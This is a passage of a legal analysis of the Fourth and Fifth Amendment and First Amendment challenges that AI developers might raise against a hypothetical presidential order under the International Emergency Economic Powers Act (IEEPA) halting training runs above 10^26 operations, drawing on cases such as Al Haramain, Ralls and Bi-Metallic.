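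The *Al Haramain* court rejected the government's argument that the "special needs" exception to the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement allowed it to freeze the charity's assets. Courts sometimes allow warrantless searches or seizures under that exception when they serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement. The judges thought the charity's interest was too great, since a blocking order effectively shuts an organisation down. The decision binds federal trial courts in California, where most large AI developers have their headquarters.

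Other courts have been less protective. According to WilmerHale, some have held that an IEEPA freeze does not give rise to a Fourth Amendment claim, and at least one found a seizure but considered it harmless. In a case about a Missouri charity, a court rejected a due process claim because the government had to act quickly to prevent the transfer of assets. A developer could argue that a data centre is much harder to move than a bank balance. The government could answer that someone can quickly copy a model's weights.

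Ellison argues that technology companies should normally receive notice, the government's unclassified reasons and a chance to respond before an IEEPA order takes effect. He draws partly on *Ralls* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that due process protected a company's completed purchases even though the government could review them on national security grounds. If the government also had classified evidence, section 1702(c) would let the judge read it without showing it to the developer.

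### A general halt and an order against one developer

The example order would apply to every developer that trains above the same limit. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that the government need not give each affected person a hearing before adopting a general rule. Developers would need to know what the order prohibited, but they would probably have no right to individual notice or a chance to reply before it took effect.

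The government could not avoid due process by wording an order aimed at one company as a general rule. If only one developer had planned a training run above 10^26 operations for the next six months, and officials had set the limit with that run in mind, a court might treat the order as a decision about that developer. Officials' messages about how they chose the number could be important evidence.

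If the President openly named one developer and forbade it to train, the developer's due process claim would be much stronger, because the order would depend on facts about that company. The developer would have a good argument that it should be able to see the unclassified reasons and respond to them. It could also bring a First Amendment claim if it had evidence that the President was punishing it for criticising him, though this would be harder to prove if the rule applied equally to its rivals.

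The Fourth Amendment claim depends more on how completely the government restricts the property than on how many companies it names. Under the example order, a developer would keep its machines and could use them to serve customers or train smaller models. Its claim that the government had seized its property would therefore be much weaker than the claim in *KindHearts*, where the charity lost the use of all its assets. Separately, inspectors enforcing the halt would need a warrant or a recognised exception to search data centres without consent.

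Either kind of order could lead to a claim under another part of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. TikTok made such a claim in 2020, but Nichols did not need to decide it. A developer subject to the example order would have trouble showing that six months without large training runs amounted to a taking, since its machines would still be valuable and usable. If it succeeded, it would usually receive compensation rather than permission to restart the run.
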